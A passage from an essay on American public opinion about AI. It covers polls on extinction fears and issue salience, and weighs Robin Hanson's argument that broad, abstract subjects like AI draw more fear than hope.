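In the first poll, by the magazine The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. Perhaps they feel, like Theusch, that nothing can be done. Many may also give pollsters answers that they don't act on or think about much afterwards. The percentage who tick "likely" in such polls is therefore a poor measure of how afraid people are.

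On this evidence, the break-in and the warnings that followed moved general opinion by a few points at most. Benchmarks probably moved it even less, since Pew's figure stayed level through three years of record scores. But pollsters seldom repeat a question just before and after a new score, so nobody has tested this properly. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare.

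### Hanson's "Modern Worries"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people would fear AI more than they hope for it almost regardless of what it did. In "Modern Worries" (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts by observing that a good outcome often needs many things to go well, and a single failure may be enough for a bad one. If a plan depends on ten things that each have a 95% chance of going well, all ten go well about 60% of the time. With fifty such things, the chance is below 8%.

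Hanson argues that when people think about their own next day, bad outcomes are rare and hopes roughly balance fears. When they think about the whole world over the next fifty years, they can combine far more possibilities into something worrying, and they can worry about abstract categories, such as "technology" or "institutions", without describing a particular disaster. He considers AI close to the extreme case, because it might affect everything that matters and has so far done little concrete harm.

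Some polls fit Hanson's argument well. In ABC's poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but only 49% thought it was bad for themselves. Workers also worry more about jobs in general than about their own. But when Quinnipiac asked specifically about people's day-to-day lives, most still expected more harm than good. At best, Hanson's argument explains why concern is high, but not why it rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, since AI was as broad and abstract a subject at both times.

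The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that most things that go wrong are not disasters, and people repair them. A plan with fifty parts, such as a wedding, may have something go wrong nine times in ten and still usually turn out fine.

Hanson concedes that the same breadth could support equally strong hopes, and that investment in AI shows people have great ones, but he claims that people who publish on the subject mostly write about fears. One reader replied that a race costing more than a trillion dollars rests entirely on hope, so hope seems to be displacing fear. Another pointed to the Hugging Face break-in as a concrete danger that people had predicted.

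The second reply fairly answers the objection that the fears lack a concrete example, though one break-in with little lasting damage doesn't support the largest fears. The first shows that strong hopes exist, but mainly among investors hoping for profit. An investor can lose only what she puts in, so a small chance of an enormous return may be worth the money even if she thinks AI will be bad for most people. The public does not share her enthusiasm. In February 2026, 54% of Americans told YouGov that companies were investing too much in AI, and 4% said too little.
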